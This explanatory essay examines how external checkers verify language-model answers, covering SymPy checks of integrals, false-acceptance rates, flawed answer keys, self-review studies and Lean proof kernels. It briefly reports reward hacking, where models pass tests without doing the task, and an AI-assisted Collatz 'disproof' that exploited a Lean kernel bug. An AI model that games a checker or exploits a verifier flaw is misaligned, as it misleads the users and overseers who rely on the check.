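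After OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be a real step toward general intelligence. He said it could instead be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with no value outside mathematics. He wanted to know how many attempts had failed and whether the system had revised its proofs after checking. These are fair questions about how widely the method applies, but a checker can only pass proofs that something else has produced, and GPT-2 would not have produced these in any number of tries.

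In November, Marcus (2026) still described language models in *The great Generative AI unraveling* as unreliable and poor at following instructions, though he granted that there was an argument that things were improving. He has a point about reliability, as chatbots' mistakes about voting that autumn showed. He also expected some failures to survive in larger models, and that has held up well. The stronger forecast was that models built on text prediction would stay too weak for serious reasoning unless engineers gave them a separate model of the world. It has held up badly, because the mathematics of 2026 is very hard to reconcile with it.

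## How an external checker separates right answers from wrong ones

People can use a language model, whether or not it understands what it writes, if another program tests its answers. Lample and Charton's calculus network, a separate transformer from GPT-2, is a good example because the researchers used the same software in two roles.

A solver finds an answer to a problem, while a checker tests whether a proposed answer is right. SymPy served as both. As a solver, it integrated only about 30% of the backward-generated test problems. As a checker, it differentiated each integral that the network proposed and compared the result with the problem. It confirmed a correct answer for more than 99% of the same test set, most of which it could not have solved alone.

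Lample and Charton write that the validity of a solution is "not provided by the model, but by an external symbolic framework". The network's probabilities could not have separated right answers from wrong ones, since it often assigned its wrong answers a probability above 90%.

Davis explains that checking an integral is much easier than finding one because the checker only has to differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the original function. Differentiating is easy, and comparing the two formulas is hard in principle but often fairly easy in practice.

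### Two checks by hand

The network's first answer for the integral of 17 cos(83x) was (1/17) sin(83x).

1. Differentiate the proposal. The derivative of sin(83x) is 83 cos(83x), so the proposal's derivative is (83/17) cos(83x).
2. Subtract the problem. (83/17) cos(83x) − 17 cos(83x) = −(206/17) cos(83x).
3. See whether the difference is zero for every x. At x = 0 it is about −12.1, so the proposal is wrong.

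The same steps confirm the correct answer, (17/83) sin(83x), because its derivative is exactly 17 cos(83x).

To check a proposed solution to a differential equation, the checker substitutes it into the equation. One of Lample and Charton's examples is xy′ − y + x = 0, with the proposed solution y = x log(c) − x log(x), where c is any positive constant.

1. Differentiate the proposal: y′ = log(c) − log(x) − 1.
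2. Multiply by x: xy′ = x log(c) − x log(x) − x, which is y − x.
3. Substitute: (y − x) − y + x = 0, so the proposal is right.

The stored answer for this problem was x log(c/x), which is the same function written differently. But the network might also propose xc − x log(x), which solves the equation too, since an arbitrary constant can replace log(c). Subtracting this from the stored answer leaves x(log(c) − c), which is never zero for positive x because log(c) is always smaller than c. A checker that only compared proposals with the stored answer would therefore reject a correct solution, so the researchers also substituted proposals into the equation. For another equation, they printed the network's top ten candidates, which were all correct and all written differently.

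### Generate-and-check

Combining a model with a checker gives a simple procedure:

1. The model produces k candidates, ranked by probability.
2. The checker tests the first one.
3. If it passes, the program returns it and stops.
4. If it fails, the checker moves on to the next candidate.
5. If none of the k candidates passes, the program returns no answer.

Fail@k is the share of problems for which none of the top k candidates is correct. This is the failure rate of this procedure with a perfect checker. For a fixed list of candidates, Fail@k can only fall or stay the same as k increases.

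A score that counts any correct candidate overstates what a user without a checker gets, because that user cannot tell which candidate is correct. On 5,000 second-order differential equations, Lample and Charton's network scored 81.2% with 50 candidates but only 43.0% with greedy decoding. A user without a checker who took the greedy answer each time would get a wrong solution to 57% of the equations and would not know which ones.

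Longer lists also take longer to check. Welleck and colleagues timed SymPy on their 3,000 sums of powers of x. Checking one candidate per problem took about five minutes, and checking up to 50 took two and a quarter hours. If every check had used its full one-second limit, checking 50 candidates per problem would have taken almost 42 hours. Checking up to 50 candidates instead of one reduced the failure rate only from about 95% to about 83%.

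### When a checker accepts wrong answers

Many checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance. How much this matters depends on how often the model is right.

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct and a the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one. Assume for now that it never rejects a correct one. Of all candidates, a share p are correct, and the checker accepts all of these. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts a share a of them. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

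p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 5% of the time and produces 10,000 answers, the checker accepts all 500 correct ones and 95 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 0.1% of the time, the checker accepts 10 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because most positive results can be false even when the test is accurate.

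| Model's success rate | a = 10% | a = 1% | a = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The bottom row is relevant in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem, found many mathematics problems that a model solved only rarely. People most want to try thousands of candidates on these problems, which also require the most accurate checker. At a success rate of 0.1%, the checker could accept only about one in 100,000 wrong answers if 99% of the answers it accepts are to be correct.

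Trying a problem more times doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. The chance of getting a correct answer stays the same on every try, as does the chance of getting a wrong answer that passes, so the first answer to pass is as likely to be wrong after 500 rejections as after none. Over a mixed set of problems, more tries can lower the share. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on half the problems and 0.1% of the time on the other half, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (a = 1%). If the model tries each problem once, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If it keeps trying until something passes, every problem gets an accepted answer, but only 53% of these answers are correct.

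Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that wrote short computer programs. A benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were really correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited tries, some of them could not match the accuracy of a single try by GPT-4o.

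The best number of tries also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even with free computing. The formula suggests that a single answer is then worth accepting only if its chance of being correct is above 80%. An answer with an 84% chance narrowly qualifies, while accepting one with a 9% chance is far worse than having no answer.

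### What a checker cannot decide

A checker can always differentiate a proposed integral, but it may not be able to tell whether the result equals the original function. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no general procedure can decide whether two formulas are equal. MathWorld's *Richardson's Theorem* states the result as the impossibility of always determining whether a formula equals zero, for formulas built from x, the rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2, using addition, multiplication, composition, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

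The theorem means that a program for comparing formulas in general will sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The designer can influence which failure is more common. Individual comparisons can still be easy, as both worked examples above were.

Welleck and colleagues had SymPy simplify the difference between the two formulas and accepted the answer only if the result was exactly zero. This method rejects a correct answer if SymPy fails to simplify the difference to zero. They left out all problems with hyperbolic functions because SymPy was poor at simplifying them.

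Mathematica has a faster test that also uses numerical approximations. Its documentation, Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ* (2007), describes it as "quick but not always accurate" and warns that it may accept a number that is merely close to zero, which would be a false acceptance. Users can choose an exact method instead, but only for certain kinds of numbers.

Testing formulas at particular values of x is good for catching errors but cannot prove an answer right, because two formulas that agree at a thousand values could still differ at another. For the integral of −100xˣ, the calculus network proposed −50x², whose derivative is −100x. At x = 1, the derivative and the integrand both equal −100, so a checker that tried only this value would accept the answer. At x = 2, they equal −200 and −400, and one clear disagreement like this is enough to reject the answer.

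Anyone using a checker with a time limit must also decide how to count the answers it doesn't finish checking. Suppose SymPy confirms 60 of 100 answers, rejects 30 and runs out of time on 10. If its verdicts are right, the network's accuracy is between 60% and 70%. Welleck and colleagues generally counted timeouts as correct, which was sensible because they were arguing that the network was unreliable and did not want to blame it for SymPy's slowness. Someone who needs a correct integral should reject those answers instead, because accepting them means accepting them unchecked. The researchers note that an answer nobody can feasibly verify is "incorrect for practical purposes".

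They made one exception, counting timeouts as wrong when they tested 50 candidates for sums of validation problems, because SymPy timed out so often.

### Turning a wrong answer into no answer

The problem −100xˣ has no integral in ordinary functions, so any formula the network could write would have been wrong. Davis pointed out in 2019 that such cases are easy to produce by slightly changing a backward-generated problem, which is certain to have an integral. The new problem almost certainly has none, but the network will still give an answer because it cannot leave a problem unanswered.

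A checker can avoid this error by differentiating each candidate and returning no answer if none of the derivatives matches the problem. Davis noted that this comparison requires a very good simplifier, since both formulas may be long and complicated.

Davis also suggested comparing the systems on random, enormously complex problems, most of which would have no integral that can be written in ordinary functions. The network would get nearly all of them wrong, while Mathematica would presumably give up or run out of time. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would win by a huge margin. With a reliable checker attached, however, the network would also return no answer for nearly all these problems, and Mathematica would lose most of its advantage.

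An abstention does not prove that the problem has no integral. The network may have missed one, or the checker may have rejected a correct candidate that it could not simplify. Proving that no integral exists requires a different method, such as the Risch algorithm, which can do so only in some cases.

### Comparing an answer with a key

Integrals are convenient to check because the problem contains everything needed. For most mathematics questions, developers instead compare a model's final answer with a stored one, both to score models and to reward them during training. The mathematics of this comparison is often trivial, but the software has to recognize the same answer in different forms.

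*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers that rely on hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest set of problems. Rules can fail to recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equivalent, or 0.5π and 90° in geometry. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers.

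Rejecting correct answers lowers the accuracy of the accepted answers much less than accepting wrong ones does. If 5% of the model's answers are correct and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, rejecting 14% of the correct answers lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 84% to 82%. The main drawback is that the user loses some good answers or has to try again.

The 99% figure depends on the model as well as the checker. Suppose a model is right half the time, the checker rejects 14% of its correct answers, and exactly 99% of the accepted answers are correct. The checker must then accept about 0.9% of wrong answers. If the same checker tested a model that was right 0.1% of the time, only about 9% of the accepted answers would be correct.

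Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers, without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection had to be a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were supposed to handle. For one checker, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a period after it.

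The checker that used SymPy had different weaknesses. It returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers, but every verdict was correct. Xin also gave it wrong answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01% and so counted 10,001 as equal to 10,000. Its false-acceptance rate averaged 16% over all sizes, but the rate for any given question was either 0% or 100%, so using the average in the formula would give a misleading result for both small and large numbers.

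SymPy can also fail to match two equal answers because it cannot parse them properly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an example in which SymPy did not match −4ni with −4in, partly because the two answers formatted the letter i differently.

The answer key itself may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe an experiment that deliberately collected wrong answers from a model to use as bad training data. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, but the key was incomplete or the software had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. Gupta and Joshi also found that checkers that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while tests of computer programs mostly err by accepting faulty ones.

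### From sums to chess moves and facts

The tasks in the earlier case studies differ in how much a successful check establishes.

| Task | How to check it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Do the calculation again | The result is correct |
| Integration | Differentiate and compare | The integral is correct, if the comparison is sound |
| Legal chess move | Replay the game and apply the rules | The rules allow the move |
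| Good chess move | Have an engine look ahead | The move is good as far as the engine can tell |
| Fact | Find a source | A source supports the claim |

A calculator that can confirm 2249 + 2251 = 4500 could also have produced the answer, so there is no reason to ask a model for it. The model is useful for turning a question in words into a calculation, but the calculator can't check that step. If a model turned the story about two trophies and another into 2 × 1 instead of 2 + 1, a calculator would still confirm that the result is 2.

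A program can check exactly whether a chess move is legal, but in most positions it can only estimate how good the move is. The move that lost GPT-2's queen to Scott Alexander was legal, so only an engine could have rejected it. Engines evaluate moves very well, but their evaluations depend on their settings and on how far ahead they search. An engine can prove a short forced checkmate by trying every defense, though it can't do this for most middlegame positions.

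A checker can't verify a fact about the world by calculation, the way it can verify an integral by differentiating it. Nobody can tell from the name "Canberra" whether it is the capital of Australia, so the checker has to consult a source, which may be wrong or out of date.

### How well checking against sources works

Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages for their claims. For a citation to establish a claim, the page has to exist, be about the right subject, support the claim and be correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that no current benchmark tests every step from the claim to the reliability of the source. A report can score well for overall quality even if a reader can't verify some of its citations.

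*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. A program can catch many of the first kind by trying the link. Catching the second kind requires reading the page, and these errors are still common. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks by Du and colleagues, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

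Even at 94% citation accuracy, readers still have a lot to check. If errors were independent, the chance that all 20 citations in a report were right would be only 29%. At 78% accuracy, it would be below 1%.

The same paper gives less favorable results from DRACO, a 2026 benchmark whose 100 tasks came from real use of the AI search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas in the test. These scores are not comparable with the 78% and 94% because the tasks and scoring differed. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and also found that they did worse on factual accuracy than on giving working links or finding relevant pages.

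Researchers are building systems that check the claims in such reports automatically. *DeepFact* (2026) describes one that reads the whole report for context, searches widely for relevant documents, and then looks in each document for the details that matter to a claim. To measure how accurate these systems are, the researchers need claims already labeled as supported or unsupported, but the labels can be disputed too. They therefore let the checking systems challenge the labels and have expert auditors review them over several rounds, a process that isn't needed to decide whether a chess move is legal.

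The false-acceptance formula also applies to factual questions. If a source-checker accepted all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, only about 46% of the GPT-2 answers it accepted on Natural Questions would be correct, because GPT-2 answered just 4.1% of the questions correctly. About 86% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were accurate and current, so more than 99% of the answers the same checker accepted would be correct.

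The second result is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats all wrong answers as equally easy to catch. A model is most likely to repeat a mistake that appears on many web pages, and a checker looking for a source may find those same pages. Finding several of them adds little evidence if they were copied from one another. Similarly, if a voter asks about a registration deadline that has recently changed, a model may give the old date and the checker may find an old page that supports it.

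## Models, programs and proof assistants as checkers

A checker is most likely to repeat a model's mistake when the checker is the model itself, because whatever produced the wrong answer may also make it look right on a second reading. Self-review is still tempting because exact checkers exist for only some kinds of question, while a user can ask any model to check its own answers.

Developers can also train a second model to score answers, or they can write a program that applies exact rules, as SymPy did for the calculus network. Researchers tested all three approaches between 2021 and 2024, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the experiments show how each kind of checker fails.

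### Asking a model to review its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review on three sets of questions: school word problems, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and trivia questions that require combining several facts. Each test had three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt tells the model to review its answer and look for problems.
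3. A third prompt asks the question again, with the review included.

The researchers repeated the review once. In a separate test, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model had the right answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopped by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school problems | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
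| GPT-3.5, combined facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, school problems | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, combined facts | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without the key, every score fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, especially on the trivia set, which had only 100 questions, but GPT-3.5's 34-point drop on common sense is far too large for that. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a prompt to find problems may lead the model to choose one of them. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Llama-2 got 62.0% of the school problems right at first, and between 43.5% and 58.0% after one review, depending on which of three prompts was used.

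Earlier papers had reported gains from self-review because they used the answer key, which prevents a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Even those gains can be misleading. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with up to two random guesses, without repeats, would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached through self-review with the answer key. GPT-4 gained less from self-review than it would have from random guessing, probably because it usually kept its first answer.

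Taking a majority vote worked better. On the school problems, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 88.2% when the researchers took the most common of nine. When three copies of the model debated the problem, also producing nine answers, the score was 83.0%. The model doesn't have to judge any answers for a vote to work, but its wrong answers must vary more than its right ones. A vote can't help when the model keeps making the same mistake.

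### Training a second model to score answers

The school problems in that test came from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 that OpenAI had published two years earlier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used it to train a separate model, called a verifier, to judge solutions:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on 7,500 problems with worked solutions.
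2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a program labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The verifier learned to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the program returned the one with the highest verifier score.

The verifier raised accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. But it was trained to approve any solution that reached the right number, even through faulty reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspect that the verifier often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the steps.

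With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. The verifier picks the solution it scores highest, so a longer list gives it more chances to pick a wrong solution that it has scored too highly. Accuracy would not have fallen with an exact checker.

### GPT-4 against exact checkers

Puzzles allow a direct comparison between self-review and exact rules. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

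- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, the answer 1 × 1 × 4 × 6 works, but 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 makes only 12.
- Graph coloring: color a set of points so that no two linked points have the same color.
- Blocksworld: list the moves that rearrange some stacks of blocks into a required order.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of planning problem with the actions and objects renamed, so that one action is called "succumb".

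A simple program can check an answer to any of these exactly. The researchers let GPT-4 try each problem up to 15 times, with either GPT-4 or an exact checker deciding when to stop.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Exact checker reports only "wrong" | Exact checker, same prompt each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
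| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. In graph coloring, this was mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of 500 colorings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% if it had rejected every coloring.

GPT-4 was a better judge in Game of 24, where it accepted 10.4% of wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of correct ones. But only about 5% of its own answers were right, so most of the answers it accepted would still be wrong.

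Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little, because repeating the same prompt did about as well as explaining the mistake. This is true of three tasks, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when the feedback said only that the plan was wrong. Blocksworld was the task GPT-4 was best at, and it seems to have been able to use an explanation there.

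The same group's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans and several checkers report problems until a plan satisfies every strict checker. When a program checked each plan by simulating it step by step, success rates reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery task, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model rarely suggested a workable plan.

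Conventional planning software already solves Blocksworld and can use far fewer resources, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that language models help with requests too loosely specified for such software. Their trial on travel planning supports this only modestly. With GPT-3.5, the best prompting methods had produced acceptable itineraries 0.7% of the time, and adding checkers raised this to roughly 4%.

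A plan that passes is correct according to the checker's rules, but a person has to write or approve those rules. If the rules leave out visa requirements, a plan can pass every check and the traveler can still be refused entry at the border.

### Using checks as rewards

A checker can also improve a model during training. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program tests them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the passing answers more likely. GPT-2's training did not test whether its text was right.

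Simonds and Yoshiyama trained their integration models this way, using a numerical calculation as the test. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards for much of the training of its reasoning model R1. A model trained with an answer key can later use what it learned on problems that have no key. Huang and colleagues' objection, that a user who already has the key doesn't need a model, therefore doesn't apply to training.

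Training mainly improves the model's first answer, so the user depends less on a checker to pick from a long list of answers. It can also encourage useful habits, such as rechecking a calculation, because they make a passing answer more likely. The improvement is most direct on tasks that a program can test, such as mathematics and programming. Models sometimes pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

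Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that models could not improve by training on plans they had checked themselves, but that plans approved by an external checker would be good training data. The later success of training with rewards from exact tests fits the second claim well.

### How well newer models catch their mistakes

Modern reasoning models can review their work before they answer, so their scores already include some self-checking. One way to estimate what they miss is to compare how often a single answer is right with how often at least one of several is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, after experts had corrected or removed faulty questions.

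| Physics benchmark | Average of four tries | Right at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 87.5% | 94.4% |

If the model had recognized every mistake and kept trying, it should have come close to the right-hand column each time. A perfect checker choosing among four answers would have added 7 to 13 percentage points. This is only an indirect measure of self-checking, but it suggests an external checker would still have been useful in 2026.

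Some systems had less need of an external checker. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less, and gave them to AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and run their own programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right in its only run, without hints or feedback on whether its answers were correct. However, it could test its work numerically, so this is not evidence about self-review by a model alone.

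Models in the same experiment sometimes clearly failed to check their own work. GLM 5.3, an openly available model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly called two of them impossible. Still, the claim that language models cannot check their reasoning at all described GPT-4 much better than it describes the systems of 2026.

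### When the answer key is wrong

Most of these scores, and many training rewards, depend on answer keys written by people. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the GSM8K problems had serious errors, but one of the three examples they printed has a wrong answer. In that problem, Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 cans in total, so the correct answer is 14 cans left.

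The printed solution adds an extra 3, gets 25, and concludes that 11 are left. A calculator would not catch this, because 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 is 25. A test using this key would mark the correct answer wrong, and a verifier trained on it would learn to reject the correct answer.

Errors like this matter more as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, independently of the model's mistakes, and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model is right 7% of the time, about as often as GPT-2 was on competition problems, only 0.3% of the answers marked wrong are really correct. If the model is right 98% of the time, about two thirds are.

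Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then rechecked them with the experts who had supplied the problems. In every case, the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and Astra's answer matched the corrected version.

When Astra's answer disagreed with the key, they had a reason to look again, but they might not have noticed an error that both shared. Two independent mistakes are unlikely to produce the same long number. A shared error is more likely if the expert also used AI to solve the problem, as some contributors did.

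Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine apparent failures on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, only 4 of the 152 cases they examined were real mistakes by the model. The others came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys or grading software. In one case the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

The corrected scores are higher for different reasons. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from about 27 right answers out of 100 to about 79 out of 87, so better grading made a large difference. On HLE-Physics, its score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but the number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the rise came from removing questions. For both benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every try, so they would have missed faulty questions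 on which it had received credit.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical proof by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones, so it needs no answer key. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the rules of logic. Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the 2026 results, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

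A very small theorem shows the method. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. It defines addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Neither rule says directly that 0 + n = n, so this needs a proof:

1. State the claim formally: for every natural number n, 0 + n = n.
2. Prove it for 0. By the first rule, 0 + 0 = 0.
3. Suppose it holds for some number b, so 0 + b = b. By the second rule, 0 + (b + 1) = (0 + b) + 1, which equals b + 1. The claim therefore holds for the next number too.
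4. Apply the principle of induction: a claim that holds for 0, and for the next number whenever it holds for one, holds for all of them.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks these steps. It doesn't have to find the proof, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can also use Lean to divide a long proof into pieces, prove them separately and put them back together. This helps when many AI agents work on one problem.

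Writing proofs in such detail used to take people a long time. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large team checked a proof that the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of. The work took from December 2020 to July 2022.

AI has made formalization much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Human reviewers had missed them, just as the physicists had missed errors in their own solutions.

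### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. A unique game has many variables, each taking one of k values, and many rules, each linking two variables. For any value of one variable, the rule allows exactly one value for the other.

You can easily check whether all the rules can hold at once by choosing a value for one variable, following the rules to the others, and trying the next value if they conflict. The problem becomes difficult when a few rules must fail, because nobody knows in advance which ones to ignore.

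The conjecture is that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from games where no choice satisfies more than a share δ. With ε and δ at 1%, for example, the task is to tell games that are at least 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

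The proof came with Lean code. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody yet understood the proof or almost any of the other results in the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. She also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that the proof uses to build hard games.

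A paper this unclear would ordinarily leave experts unsure whether the theorem was true, but the Lean code let Aaronson be "pretty sure" of the proof before anyone had understood it. However, the Lean code could not make the argument easier to learn from or show which of its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

### How far to trust the kernel

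The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after that user reported the bug.

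The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two independent programs rarely fail on the same proof by accident, but an AI system searching for anything the checkers will accept may find a proof that exploits bugs in both, just as a long list of solutions could include one that fooled the GSM8K verifier. One Lean developer suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models had become good enough to find them.

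In October, Lean began to include four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs, and a single command can run a proof through all of them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that the kernel's checking rules cannot lead to a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The software that runs this kernel could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share the same flaw.

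### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Kernel checking cannot establish whether a formal statement means what its author intended, however many kernels are used. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

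In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. If someone writes "p + q − n = 0" to mean "p + q = n", the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upward, even though their sum is always 6. A faulty statement of this kind passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran.

A similar slip could weaken the Unique Games theorem. If the formal statement said "for some ε and δ" instead of "for any", Lean could accept a proof of a much easier result. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely connected to the prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The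 stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but an expert has to read only the statement and its definitions.

Lean code may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's formal proof about fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. Any proof that Lean accepts is enough to establish the theorem if the formal statement is right, but a reader can't assume that the Lean check covers the steps in the paper.

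Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text into formal language. Like Richardson's theorem about comparing formulas, their result rules out a method that always works, but individual translations can still be easy to judge.

Before relying on a Lean proof that an AI wrote, a careful user would check four things:

- The code contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
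- It adds no axioms beyond the standard ones.
- Current versions of several kernels accept it.
- The statement and its definitions mean what the author says they mean.

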